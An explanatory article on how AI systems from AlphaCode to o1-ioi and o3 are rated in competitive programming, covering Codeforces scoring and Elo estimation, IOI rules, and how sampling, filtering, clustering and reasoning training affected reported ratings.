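# Competitive programming ratings of AI systems, from AlphaCode to o3 and the informatics olympiads

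## Codeforces ratings, olympiad scores and the question of a break

In competitive programming, people write short programs under a time limit to solve algorithmic puzzles, and a server judges each program by running it. The most active contest site is Codeforces, which a group under Mikhail Mirzayanov launched in 2009. The main championship for school students is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly individual contest.

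Since 2022, AI developers have used programming contests and ratings to measure their systems. They give a system the problems from a contest, compare its results with those of the human contestants, and estimate the Codeforces rating that a person with the same results would have. DeepMind's AlphaCode was estimated at 1238 in February 2022. OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering, was estimated at 2724 in December 2024. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the tests behind o3's rating. The meaning of these two figures depends on how a contest works and how a place in the standings is converted into a rating.

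### What a contest problem asks for

A contest problem is a page of text that gives a task, the input format, the maximum input size and a couple of small examples. The contestant submits source code. The server runs it on hidden tests and accepts it only if every output is correct and every run stays within time and memory limits.

Take an invented problem. The input is a target and a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers; the program must print YES if two numbers in the list add up to the target and NO if none do, within two seconds. The obvious method tries every pair. It is correct, and on a list of ten numbers it answers at once. But the longest list has about 20 billion pairs, so a machine that checks a billion pairs a second needs twenty seconds, and the solution fails on time. (Storing the sum of every pair in a table would fail on memory too.)

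A better method sorts the list and then adds the smallest and largest numbers. If the sum is too big, the program drops the largest number, because even the smallest possible partner makes the sum too big. If the sum is too small, it drops the smallest number, because even the largest possible partner leaves the sum too small. Each step removes a number, so the search ends within 200,000 steps. Sorting takes a few million more, and the total is still well within the time limit.

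Both programs would pass the small examples printed with the problem. Much of the difficulty in competitive programming is finding a method whose number of steps fits the limit, and on hard problems that can take several insights.

### A Codeforces round

A typical round lasts two hours or a little more. Under the original contest rules of Codeforces it had five problems, worth 500 points for the easiest and 2,500 for the hardest. The value of a problem drops as the clock runs. djm03178, a Codeforces user who wrote a guide to the scoring, gives the formula for a problem with initial value x, in a contest of d minutes, for someone who solves it at minute t after w wrong submissions:

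score = max(0.3x, x − ⌊120·x·t / (250·d)⌋ − 50w)

In a two-hour round, a 1,000-point problem loses 4 points a minute. Someone who solves it after ten minutes on the third attempt loses 40 points for time and 100 for the two failed attempts, and so scores 860. A correct first attempt in the last minute still earns a little over 520, and a correct solution always earns at least 300, no matter how late it is or how many failed attempts came before it.

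During the round, the server runs only a subset of the tests, called "pretests". It runs the full set afterwards, and some solutions that passed the pretests then fail. Contestants who have locked in their solution to a problem can also read other solutions to it from their room of a few dozen people and submit an input meant to break one. A contestant gains 100 points if the input works and loses 50 if it doesn't. Contestants are ranked by total points, and only their rank affects their rating.

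Some rounds, including those for weaker contestants, use a simpler rule that ranks contestants by the number of problems they solve. Ties go to the contestant with fewer penalty minutes. Each solved problem adds its solving time to the penalty, plus ten minutes for each earlier wrong submission.

Codeforces sorts contestants into divisions by rating. Division 1 is for people at 1900 or above and has the hardest problems. Division 2 is for those below, though since 2018 people between 1900 and 2099 can take part in either for rating. Division 3 takes people below 1600 and Division 4 people below 1400. Stronger contestants may enter an easier round "out of competition", with no effect on their rating. The site also gives titles to bands of the scale:

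| Rating | Title |
|---|---|
| 1600–1899 | Expert |
| 1900–2099 | Candidate Master |
| 2100–2299 | Master |
| 2300–2399 | International Master |
| 2400–2599 | Grandmaster |
| 2600–2999 | International Grandmaster |
| 3000 and above | Legendary Grandmaster |

The ranks below Expert are Specialist, Pupil and Newbie, in descending order. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 falls in the Pupil band, and o3's 2724 is in the International Grandmaster band. Two people, Gennady Korotkevich and Lingyu Jiang, have at times had ratings above 4000.

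Few Codeforces users reach the upper rating bands. When the site redrew the boundaries in October 2015, its counts of active users added up to 23,168. Of these, 1,816 were rated 1900 or higher, and four had reached 2900, then the threshold for Legendary Grandmaster. Codeforces redrew the bands because an influx of new users and imperfect formulas had inflated ratings, making the top titles easier to reach than in 2013. It raised the Division 1 boundary from 1700 to 1900. Ratings from different years are therefore not exactly comparable, but a correction of 200 points is still small compared with the 1,486 points that separate AlphaCode from o3.

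### From a placing to a rating

The Codeforces rating adapts the Elo system, which chess uses for games between two players, to contests with thousands of entrants. Its core is a formula for the chance that contestant A finishes above contestant B, given their ratings R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The odds depend only on the difference between the two ratings. With a lead of 100 points, A finishes higher 64% of the time, or odds of about 16 to 9. Each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 400 gives 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 gives 100 to 1. By this formula, the odds of o3 finishing above AlphaCode are about 5,200 to 1. That figure is more arithmetic than forecast, since no one could run enough contests to check it, but it shows how steep the scale is.

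A contestant's expected place follows from these pairwise chances. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015) defines it as one plus the sum, over all other entrants, of the chance that each finishes higher. In its example from a 2015 Division 1 round, Korotkevich ("tourist") had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7, while another top contestant, rated 3029, had an expected place of about 10.7. Even Korotkevich, the strongest entrant by a wide margin, could not count on first place, because his small chances of losing to each of many opponents added up.

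To estimate a newcomer's rating, one runs this calculation backwards to find the rating at which the expected place equals the place actually taken. A higher rating always means a better expected place, so at most one rating fits, and a computer finds it by repeated guessing.

Suppose an AI system with no rating enters a contest against four people rated 2400, 2000, 1600 and 1200, and comes second. The table gives the chance that each person finishes above the system, and the system's resulting expected place, for several guesses at its rating.

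| Guess | 2400 | 2000 | 1600 | 1200 | Expected place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.969 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0.031 | 3.00 |
| 2200 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 2.03 |
| 2300 | 0.640 | 0.151 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 1.81 |
| 2215 | 0.744 | 0.225 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 2.00 |

A rating of 1800 is too low because it gives an expected rank of third, and 2300 is too high because it gives an expected rank better than second. The rating that gives an expected rank of second is about 2215.

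The same small field exposes two weaknesses of the method. If the system had placed third instead of second, its estimated rating would have been 1800, which is 415 points lower. One place usually matters far less in a field of thousands, though a single contest is still a noisy measurement. The second weakness is that the method can't give a finite rating to a system that finishes first or last. For a system that finishes first, the chances of losing to each opponent would have to add up to zero, and no finite rating achieves that. A win shows that the system is strong compared with this field, but not by how much.

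Small choices in the formula matter most near the top for the same reason. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codeforces ratings for language models, gives the equation without the added 1. In a large field, this shifts the result by one place, which hardly anyone would notice. In the example above, it would give second place a rating of 1800 instead of 2215.

The rating of a real Codeforces account changes more slowly. The site takes the geometric mean of the contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating that corresponds to that mean, and moves the contestant's rating halfway towards it. Suppose the runner-up in the example had been a person who already held a rating of 1800. With an expected place of 3 and an actual place of 2, the geometric mean is about 2.45, which corresponds to a rating of about 2025. The person's new rating would be about 1912,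 before a small correction against inflation, whereas a newcomer with the same result would get an estimate of 2215. Estimated ratings for AI systems are usually not based on a contest history, and how much luck affects them depends on how many contests the developers averaged over.

### Ratings for problems

Codeforces also rates its problems on the same scale as its contestants. When MikeMirzayanov introduced the feature, he explained that a problem's rating is roughly the rating at which a contestant has a 50% chance of solving it during a round. The Elo formula gives the chances at other ratings by treating the problem as the opponent. Someone rated 200 points above the problem solves it about three times in four, and someone 400 points above it about nine times in ten.

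Problem ratings give a rough cross-check on any estimated rating. A system that performs at 2700 should solve about half of the problems rated 2700 and nearly all of those rated 1900. If it fails on many easy ones, its performance is too uneven for a single rating to describe well.

Problem ratings also contain errors, because they are based on how people performed under time pressure. One user complained beneath the announcement that the problem "Monsters and Potions" was rated 2500 but deserved about 1500, because entrants had been too lazy to read its long statement during the contest. In a later post, MikeMirzayanov acknowledged a related fault in Division 3 rounds. Strong unofficial entrants often skipped the hardest problems, and the calculation counted each skip as a strong contestant's failure to solve the problem, which made the ratings too high. A language model has no reason to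 skip a problem because it is long or dull, so a few highly rated problems may be much easier for it than those ratings suggest.

### The International Olympiad in Informatics

The IOI has two competition days, with three problems and five hours on each. Every problem is worth up to 100 points, for a maximum of 600. Under the IOI 2025 contest rules, contestants write in C++ and may submit at most 50 times per problem.

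Unlike Codeforces, olympiads give partial credit for a problem, which matters for AI systems. Each problem has subtasks, usually versions with smaller inputs or extra assumptions, and each subtask is worth part of the points. If the pair-sum problem above appeared at an olympiad, one subtask might limit lists to 2,000 numbers. That makes about two million pairs, few enough for the slow method to pass and earn, say, 30 of the 100 points.

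A program's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any test in that subtask, so it has to get every test right for full marks. The final score is the sum of the best scores for each subtask across all submissions. In the rules' example, a contestant's first program earns 30 points on one subtask and 10 on another, and the second earns 0 and 40. The final score is 70, although each program earned only 40 on its own.

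Contestants lose no points for wrong submissions or for working slowly within the five hours. After each attempt they see their score on every subtask and, for any subtask not fully solved, the type of failure on one of its tests. With 50 attempts per problem, a contestant who can write programs quickly can learn a good deal from this feedback. In a standard Codeforces round, each wrong attempt would carry a 50-point penalty.

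IOI medals depend on the other contestants' scores. Under the 2024 IOI regulations, the gold threshold is the highest score that gives gold to at least a twelfth of contestants, which is the 28th-best score in a field of 330. At least a quarter of contestants receive gold or silver, and at least half receive a medal.

The gold-medal threshold varies a lot from year to year. It was about 360 points in 2024. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 438.3 for 2025 and 361.12 for 2026, when the best human scored 498.27. A score of 400 would have won gold in 2024 and 2026 but not in 2025, so an AI system's olympiad points mean little without the year. A gold medal also means a place in the top twelfth of a field of school students, a different population from the adults and students at the top of Codeforces.

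### A break or a steepening

The rise of almost 1,500 points in under three years from AlphaCode to o3 could be a break or a steepening. A break is a sudden jump to a level well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date, after which progress might continue at its old pace. A steepening is a lasting increase in the yearly rate of improvement, without any single large step. Telling them apart requires results from after the rise and the rate before it, so that the advance can be expressed in years of prior progress (its size divided by the earlier yearly gain). It also requires ratings produced by the same method, which these were not. Evaluators chose different contests, allowed different numbers of attempts and counted failed attempts differently. Zheng and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which was rated 2029 in one report and 1530 in a later report on the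 same version. That difference is about a third of the rise from AlphaCode to o3.

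## AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2, 2022–2023

DeepMind announced AlphaCode on 2 February 2022. Earlier language models had solved only a few percent of contest problems. AlphaCode placed near the middle of the field in ordinary Codeforces rounds by generating an enormous number of programs for each problem and discarding nearly all of them. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes the system and the calculation behind its estimated rating of 1238.

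### From problem text to ten submissions

AlphaCode's core is a language model, a neural network that writes a program piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. DeepMind trained it in two stages. Pretraining used 715 gigabytes of public code in a dozen programming languages from GitHub, a code-sharing site. After this stage, the model could write code but was nearly useless in contests. Fine-tuning then used 13,328 contest problems and human submissions to them, including wrong ones. Each submission was labeled correct or incorrect so that the team could later ask the model for a correct one.

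Pretraining still improved results. With 100,000 attempts per problem, a small pretrained version of the model solved 21.5% of a held-out validation set of newer problems, compared with 10.5% without pretraining.

All the training data dated from 14 July 2021 or earlier, and all the test problems were newer. The team checked this split by trying one stored solution from each training problem on every validation problem. These solved 4.1% of the validation problems when the team split the problems at random, and none when it split them by date.

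For each new problem, the model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To vary them, the team put a random difficulty rating and random topic tags in each prompt, which pushed the model towards different algorithms. These were guesses because Codeforces publishes the real ratings and tags only after a contest.

AlphaCode could submit at most ten of these programs, a limit the team chose to imitate the penalty for wrong attempts. It picked them in two steps, the first of which, filtering, runs every candidate on the example inputs in the problem statement and discards those that give the wrong output. For the largest model, with 41 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), an average of 0.73% of candidates passed, or 7,300 out of a million. A program that passes the examples can still be wrong. With a million candidates per problem, this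 model produced at least one program that passed the examples for 92% of the validation problems, but it solved only about a third of all the validation problems.

The second step is clustering. Another model, trained for this purpose, writes 50 new test inputs for the problem. The correct outputs are unknown, but clustering only requires comparing the programs' outputs with each other. AlphaCode groups programs that give the same outputs, then submits one program from the largest cluster, one from the second largest, and so on. Larger clusters are more likely to contain correct programs because correct programs tend to agree, while wrong ones can fail in many different ways.

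In the pair-sum problem from the previous section, a program that only adds neighbouring numbers might pass two small examples by luck. On some of the 50 new inputs it would print NO where a correct program prints YES, so the two would land in different clusters. But the slow program that tries every pair gives the same outputs as the fast one, so if the generated inputs are short, both end up in the same cluster, and clustering does not help AlphaCode choose the fast one.

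One of AlphaCode's weaknesses was that some of its programs were slow. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) ran 44 AlphaCode programs from DeepMind's website on maximum-size inputs. All 44 counted as correct, and they comprised one C++ and one Python program for each of 22 problems. At least eight of the C++ programs and five of the Python programs did not finish within five seconds.

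### Ten contests in December 2021

DeepMind evaluated AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests between 1 and 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) explains that the team simulated AlphaCode's participation, with permission from Codeforces, rather than entering it live.

The team assumed that AlphaCode ran on 7,500 of Google's AI chips for the whole of each simulated contest. For each problem, AlphaCode made one submission about 12 minutes in, five more at the one-hour mark and the rest after 108 minutes, or sooner if enough candidates had passed the examples. The team sent the chosen programs to the real Codeforces judge, scored them under each contest's own rules and looked up where that score would have placed. It did this three times, reshuffling the same pool of candidates for the second and third runs.

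AlphaCode's average ranking was "top 54.3%", meaning that 54.3% of participants did better on average. Its averages for single contests ranged from 20.9% to 73.9%.

Li and colleagues also give a best case of 48.4% and a worst case of 77.2%. Both assume the same solved problems and failed attempts, but the best case gives every correct program the smallest possible time penalty and the worst case gives it the largest. AlphaCode's speed depends on how many chips are used to generate programs. With more than 7,500 chips, it could have gained at most six percentage points from speed alone, whereas with far fewer it could have lost up to 23.

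Submission time affects AlphaCode's ranking this much because it solved so few problems. Within the ten-submission limit, it solved between 15 and 18 problems per run, fewer than two per contest. Most were the easiest problems, which thousands of people had also solved, so time and penalties decided the order. In one contest, AlphaCode solved only the first problem, rated 800, but did so in two minutes and placed in the top 46.3%. If it had submitted the same program at the last moment, it would have placed in the top 95.7%.

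Failed attempts could lower a run's ranking just as much. In another contest, all three runs again solved only the easiest problem. Two solved it on the first attempt and placed in the top 47.2% and 48.9%. The third solved it after four failed attempts and placed in the top 91.2%.

In the second and third runs, the team also tested AlphaCode without the limit of ten submissions. Its average placing improved from about 51.3% to 48.8%, but it needed an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, compared with 2.4 under the limit. The hardest problem it solved had a rating of 1800 and was solved after 91 failed attempts, while the hardest it solved within the limit had a rating of 1700.

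The test procedure favored AlphaCode by giving it information that a live contestant would not have had. Some problems accept several different correct outputs, and for these the team replaced the printed example output with the one that most human solutions produced. The change affected about five of the 23 problems that AlphaCode solved in at least one run.

### How ten placings became 1238

To get a rating, the team treated AlphaCode as a contestant who had entered the ten contests in order. After each contest, it updated AlphaCode's rating as Codeforces would for a real account and used the new rating to calculate the expected place in the next contest. It did this separately for each of the three runs and averaged the results, which gave 1238. As a check, it recalculated the ratings of real participants and came within 15 points of their actual ratings.

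Early contests count less than later ones in such a replay. According to *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System*, a post by the Codeforces user rng_58 (2017), roughly 25% of a new rating comes from the latest contest and 75% from everything before it. After ten contests, the starting value keeps a weight of about 0.75¹⁰, or 6%. Li and colleagues don't give their starting value, but it hardly matters. The calculation starts from 1400 in the scheme that MikeMirzayanov introduced for new accounts. Starting from 1500, as Codeforces did before, would raise the final figure by only about 6 points.

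The last three contests make up about 58% of the rating. A rating based on ten replayed contests is therefore less stable than it sounds, especially for a system that could drop by more than 40 percentage points because of four failed attempts at an easy problem. Still, 1238 is plausible. Una_Shem, a Codeforces user who looked at AlphaCode's submissions on the day of the announcement, guessed that it would be rated about 1300 in real contests.

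AlphaCode's rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months, but it was in the top 54.3% of contest entrants. A user who enters twenty contests in six months counts once among active users but is an entrant in all twenty contests. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger users compete more regularly, which would make them a larger share of a typical contest than of the user list.

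Of every 100 active users, 28 are above AlphaCode. To make up 54.3% of a contest's entrants, those 28 would have to enter about three times as often as the other 72. That seems possible, but newcomers' displayed ratings may also explain part of the difference. Under MikeMirzayanov's scheme, the site calculates a newcomer's rating from 1400 but displays around 500 after the first contest, and the two figures meet only after six contests. If the team compared AlphaCode with displayed ratings, it would have underrated many newcomers, and "top 28%" would overstate AlphaCode's standing.

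AlphaCode's rating of 1238 can also be checked against the ratings of the problems it solved. With 100,000 candidates per problem, the largest model solved 69.5% of test problems rated between 800 and 1100, and 35.4% of those between 1200 and 1500. It would therefore solve half of problems rated somewhere near 1200, which fits its own rating well. But it was less reliable on easy problems than a person rated 1238, who should solve about 84% of problems rated around 950.

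### What a larger sampling budget bought

AlphaCode solved more problems when it wrote more programs, even though it could still submit only ten. The table gives the share of validation problems that two sizes of the model solved with filtering and clustering.

| Programs per problem | 1 billion parameters | 41 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.2% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 18.0% | 26.2% |
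| 100,000 | 24.1% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 28.4% | 34.2% |

These figures are too high because many slow programs passed the validation tests. When the team checked accepted programs for 50 problems by hand, 46% were wrong or too slow. (The Codeforces placings aren't affected, since the site's own judge ran the programs.) The trend is still informative. For the larger model, each tenfold increase in the sampling budget added an average of 4.4 percentage points. At that rate, solving half the problems would take about four billion programs per problem, and the gains were already shrinking.

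A developer could raise the score by using more computation, but the amount needed grew exponentially. A better model also helped, since the larger model solved more problems with 100,000 programs than the smaller one did with a million.

Generating more programs did not raise the solve rate when the team submitted ten of them at random, without filtering. Perfect selection would have given a solve rate well above what clustering achieved. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 therefore applies to the whole system of sampling, filtering and clustering, which makes it hard to compare with the rating of a model that writes one answer. In 2024, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o got a lower estimated rating than AlphaCode.

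Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought this dependence on sampling was a serious limit. In *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022), he called the system an astonishing accomplishment but compared its method to very well-trained monkeys typing *Hamlet*. He reasoned that if the number of samples needed grows exponentially with program length, and a 20-line program takes a million, then a 200-line program might take 10⁶⁰, though he said this was a guess until somebody tested it.

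His other objection was that AlphaCode could not work without the example inputs and outputs. He expected its success rate to fall by a factor of about 100 without them, whereas human contestants could usually manage with some extra effort. This seems right about the original AlphaCode, which relied on the examples to filter out 99% of its candidate programs. The first objection was more a prediction about future systems, and AlphaCode 2 soon provided some evidence on it.

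### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind published the *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* on 6 December 2023, together with the release of Gemini, Google's new family of general-purpose language models. AlphaCode 2 kept its predecessor's basic procedure, generating up to a million programs per problem and submitting at most ten, but replaced the models.

AlphaCode 2 was built on Gemini Pro, a mid-sized Gemini model. The team fine-tuned it on about 15,000 contest problems and 30 million human programs, varying the training settings to produce several models, then briefly trained these on a smaller, higher-quality dataset. It drew an equal share of the samples from each model, because different models make different mistakes. This time the models wrote only in C++, because the team had found their C++ programs to be better than their Python ones.

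Filtering removed about 95% of the candidates, compared with 99% for AlphaCode, and left an average of 50,000 per problem. The system then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs and kept the ten largest clusters. In a new final step, a second copy of Gemini Pro, fine-tuned as a scoring model, estimated the probability that each program was correct, and AlphaCode 2 submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster. This lets the system favour the fast pair-sum program over the slow one, if the scoring model has learned to recognise the difference.

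The evaluation used the 77 problems from 12 recent contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. The contests were either Division 2 rounds or combined rounds for Divisions 1 and 2. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems (about 33), compared with 25% (about 19) for the original AlphaCode.

The gain in sampling efficiency was far larger. AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode's results with a million. Its solve rate again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, from about 25% with 100 programs to 43% with a million, or 4.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase. AlphaCode's solve rate rose at almost the same pace, but from a much lower level and on a different set of problems.

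This answers part of Davis's worry, since the number of samples needed for a given result can fall by a factor of 10,000 in less than two years. It doesn't show what happens with much longer programs, and AlphaCode 2 still depends on examples. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the system relies heavily on being able to filter out bad programs and was too costly to run at scale. The sample count also doesn't include the cost of each sample, which the technical report omits.

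The team estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants on average. They divided every score in a contest by the best human score, averaged the results over the 12 contests, and found where AlphaCode 2's average fell on the human curve. The chart shows AlphaCode 2 at 87% and AlphaCode at 46%, the latter consistent with AlphaCode's earlier "top 54.3%" ranking. *Gemini* (2023), the report on the underlying models, rounds AlphaCode's share up to 50%. In its two best contests, AlphaCode 2 beat more than 99.5% of participants.

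These placings again depend on an assumption about time, namely that AlphaCode 2 works through the problems from easiest to hardest and finishes sampling for the last one at the two-hour mark. The account is also much less detailed than the one for AlphaCode, with no best and worst cases, repeated runs or results for single problems. It gives no cut-off dates for the training data, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the problems were new to the model.

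Google DeepMind published no numerical rating for AlphaCode 2. It places the system "just between" the Expert and Candidate Master categories, and *Gemini* gives only the percentile. The boundary between the two titles is at 1900, but the team derived the position from a percentile of entrants and reports no contest replay like the one that produced AlphaCode's rating of 1238. Any number for AlphaCode 2 in a later comparison is therefore an inference, and it can differ depending on whether it is based on the title or the percentile.

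## GPT-4o, o1 and the competition system o1-ioi in 2024

DeepMind built AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 for programming contests. General chat models did much worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4, then the company's best model, a Codeforces rating of 392, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, 260. Both ratings are below the 5th percentile, although GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam.

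GPT-4's rating of 392 is so low partly because of how OpenAI calculated it. OpenAI tested the model on ten recent contests, with ten attempts per problem, and simulated each contest 100 times. After each simulation, it repeated the rating update with the same result until the rating stopped changing, which happens when the expected place equals the actual place. It then averaged all the ratings. In about half of the simulations the model solved nothing, and OpenAI counted these as a rating of 0. If that share holds for GPT-4, its other simulations must have averaged about 780. Its rating in its best contest was around 1300. Because the average combines complete failures with fair results, few individual simulations would have produced a rating near 392.

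GPT-4 solved 67% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. On LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. The drop suggests that it mostly failed at finding an algorithm rather than at writing the code.

### Why GPT-4o rated below AlphaCode

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, gives GPT-4o, the company's main chat model at the time, a rating of 808. That is in the 11th percentile and 430 points below the rating of AlphaCode, which was two and a half years older.

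GPT-4o and AlphaCode could both make ten submissions per problem, but AlphaCode chose its ten by filtering and clustering up to a million programs. OpenAI reports no such pool or selection strategy for GPT-4o. AlphaCode would have done very badly without them, because only 0.73% of the programs from its largest model passed the examples. Ten programs drawn at random would have included a passing one at most about 7% of the time. GPT-4o therefore probably wrote better programs, on average, than AlphaCode's model did.

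The figure of 808 is also rough. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI's test contests were Division 1 rounds, some also open to Division 2. The easiest problem in one of these contests was rated 1700, and a contestant rated 808 would solve such a problem about 0.6% of the time. A model's result in a round like that can show that it is weak but gives little indication of how weak.

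The rise from GPT-4's 392 to GPT-4o's 808 doesn't measure progress well, because the ratings come from different calculations. On the day OpenAI published the 808 rating, it also published a chart showing 900, apparently for GPT-4o, in its announcement of the smaller model o1-mini.

### What training on chains of thought changes

The September announcement introduced o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and released an early version called o1-preview.

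A chat model such as GPT-4o starts writing its answer almost at once. If it begins the pair-sum problem with a program that tries every pair, it will probably finish that program, even though the method is too slow for the longest list. A chain of thought lets the model work through the problem before it answers. It might consider trying every pair, calculate that this will take too long, and switch to sorting the list.

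Chat models could already write out their steps when asked. Reinforcement learning changes which steps the model tends to write. In outline, the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks the answers, and training makes the chains of thought that led to correct answers more likely. Contest problems suit this training because a computer can check a program by running it. AlphaCode, by contrast, was trained on programs that people had submitted, which don't record the reasoning behind them.

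OpenAI has not published its full training method for o1. Tossaporn Saengja, who has written about these results from a competitive programmer's point of view, thinks it probably resembles the one behind DeepSeek-R1, which rewards answers that a computer can verify. OpenAI says o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that wasn't working. OpenAI also trained it to write and run code while it worked, so it could test and fix a draft before answering.

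Chain-of-thought reasoning uses test-time compute differently from AlphaCode, because the model can use an early failure to guide its next step. AlphaCode wrote its programs independently, so mistakes in the first could not help it improve the millionth.

OpenAI rated o1-preview at 1258 (62nd percentile) and o1 at 1673 (89th percentile). With ten submissions per problem, o1-preview roughly matched AlphaCode's rating of 1238. The 865-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 implies odds of about 145 to 1 that o1 finishes higher in a contest.

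*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* credits reinforcement learning with o1's improvement over GPT-4o, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the two started from the same pretrained model, so other differences may have contributed. The 415-point gap between o1-preview and o1 is better evidence of the effect of reinforcement learning, since the paper attributes it to further training.

In its announcement of the small model o1-mini, OpenAI (2024) says the model went through the same reinforcement learning process as o1, after pretraining focused on science, mathematics and programming. Its rating was 1650, nearly level with o1 and almost 400 points above o1-preview, at a fifth of o1-preview's price. Evidently, a rating in this range did not require a large model. On HumanEval, o1-mini scored 92.4%, barely above the 90.2% that the announcement's chart appears to show for GPT-4o. The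 extra training made little difference on HumanEval's short exercises but a very large one on contest problems, where the main difficulty is finding the method.

Even so, o1 didn't set a record, since Google DeepMind had placed AlphaCode 2 near the 1900 boundary nine months earlier. The jump in 2024 was in how well a general model performed without a purpose-built selection system.

### The second rating for o1

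When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, it gave o1 a rating of 1891, which was 218 points higher than in September. OpenAI does not seem to have explained the change. Codeforces users tried to work out the reason in the comments on a post by Qingyu. One thought the figure belonged to o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI had trained for the informatics olympiad, until another pointed out that OpenAI had rated o1-ioi at 1807. A third guessed that it was o1 with more compute, as in the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro subscription.

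More compute can raise a rating. OpenAI (2025) released the small model o3-mini with a choice of three levels of reasoning effort. Its rating rose with each level, reaching 2073 at the highest.

But this explanation fits o1 badly. According to the September announcement, OpenAI evaluated o1 at its maximal test-time compute setting unless otherwise specified, so 1673 was probably already a high-compute figure. The results for "o1 pro mode", a version that thinks for longer, are also evidence against it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, published about two weeks before the o3 announcement, compares this mode with o1-preview and o1. Beebom's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Pro, Costs $200 a Month* reports the Codeforces scores from its chart as 62 for o1-preview and 90 for pro mode. The 62 matches o1-preview's percentile from September, so the 90 is presumably a percentile too. In September, 1673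 was the 89th percentile and 1807 the 93rd, so pro mode would be rated a little above 1700, well short of 1891.

OpenAI may instead have tested a newer version of the model. In September o1 was unfinished, and only the preview was available to users. According to the o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025), comparison figures for live models come from their latest versions and can differ slightly from those published at launch. A newer version doesn't explain pro mode's 90th percentile, because the finished o1 was already out by then. Alternatively, OpenAI may have changed the test contests, since it used mostly Division 2 problems during training and built its Division 1 set later.

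In February 2025, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* again gave o1's rating as 1673, without mentioning 1891. The lower figure is the better one to compare with o1-ioi's rating, because the paper presents the two together. The choice matters more when comparing o1 with o3, whose rating of 2724 is 1,051 points above the lower figure and 833 above the higher one.

### Training and selection in o1-ioi

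OpenAI made o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics by continuing o1's reinforcement learning with a focus on difficult programming problems, C++ and the olympiad's submission format. It then added a selection strategy much like AlphaCode's. The team measured the rating at each stage, so the results give some idea of how much of it came from the model and how much from the selection.

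| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | |
| o1-ioi, after further training | 1807 | 93rd | 134 |
| o1-ioi, with a filter on public tests | 2092 | 96th | 285 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th | 122 |

The complete o1-ioi system was rated 541 points higher than o1. About a quarter of that gain came from further training and about three quarters from selecting which programs to submit. The largest single gain came from the simplest measure, rejecting any program that failed the public tests, which are the examples printed with the problem.

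The 285-point gain is surprising at first, because o1-ioi could already run its code against those examples while it was thinking. Either it often failed to do so, or it gave an answer anyway when it couldn't find a program that passed. A filter also needs spare programs to replace the ones it rejects. OpenAI doesn't say how many programs it generated per problem in the Codeforces tests, so some of the gain may come from extra sampling.

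The gains from the better model and from the selection strategy cannot be separated completely. OpenAI published no result for the original o1 with that strategy, and a better model may benefit from selection more or less than a weaker one. The same trained model could be rated 1807 or 2214, depending on how OpenAI chose its submissions.

### How the selection strategy worked

OpenAI built its strategy around the olympiad's scoring by subtask. It wrote a separate version of the problem statement for each subtask, leaving out the information about the others, and had o1-ioi write 10,000 programs for each version. (Another passage in the paper says 10,000 per problem. For a problem with five subtasks, the first reading means 50,000 programs.)

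OpenAI then clustered the programs by their outputs, as in AlphaCode. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote small programs that generated 256 random test inputs. Some inputs could break the rules of the subtask, for instance by containing too many numbers, so the model also wrote validators, which are programs that check whether an input is allowed. OpenAI kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, so a few faulty validators could not spoil the set.

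AlphaCode had submitted from its largest clusters first, whereas OpenAI ranked clusters by score. It scored each program using a learned estimate of its quality, any errors on the generated inputs and any failures on the public tests. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for every submission already made from it. A small cluster could therefore rank above a large one if its programs scored better, and a cluster that kept failing gradually moved down the list. OpenAI chose the weights for these factors by trying random combinations in simulated submissions on problems from earlier olympiads.

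The system could submit up to 50 programs per problem. It cycled through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the best program from the highest-scoring cluster. Once it had full marks on a subtask, it stopped working on it and used the result to narrow down the programs for the others.

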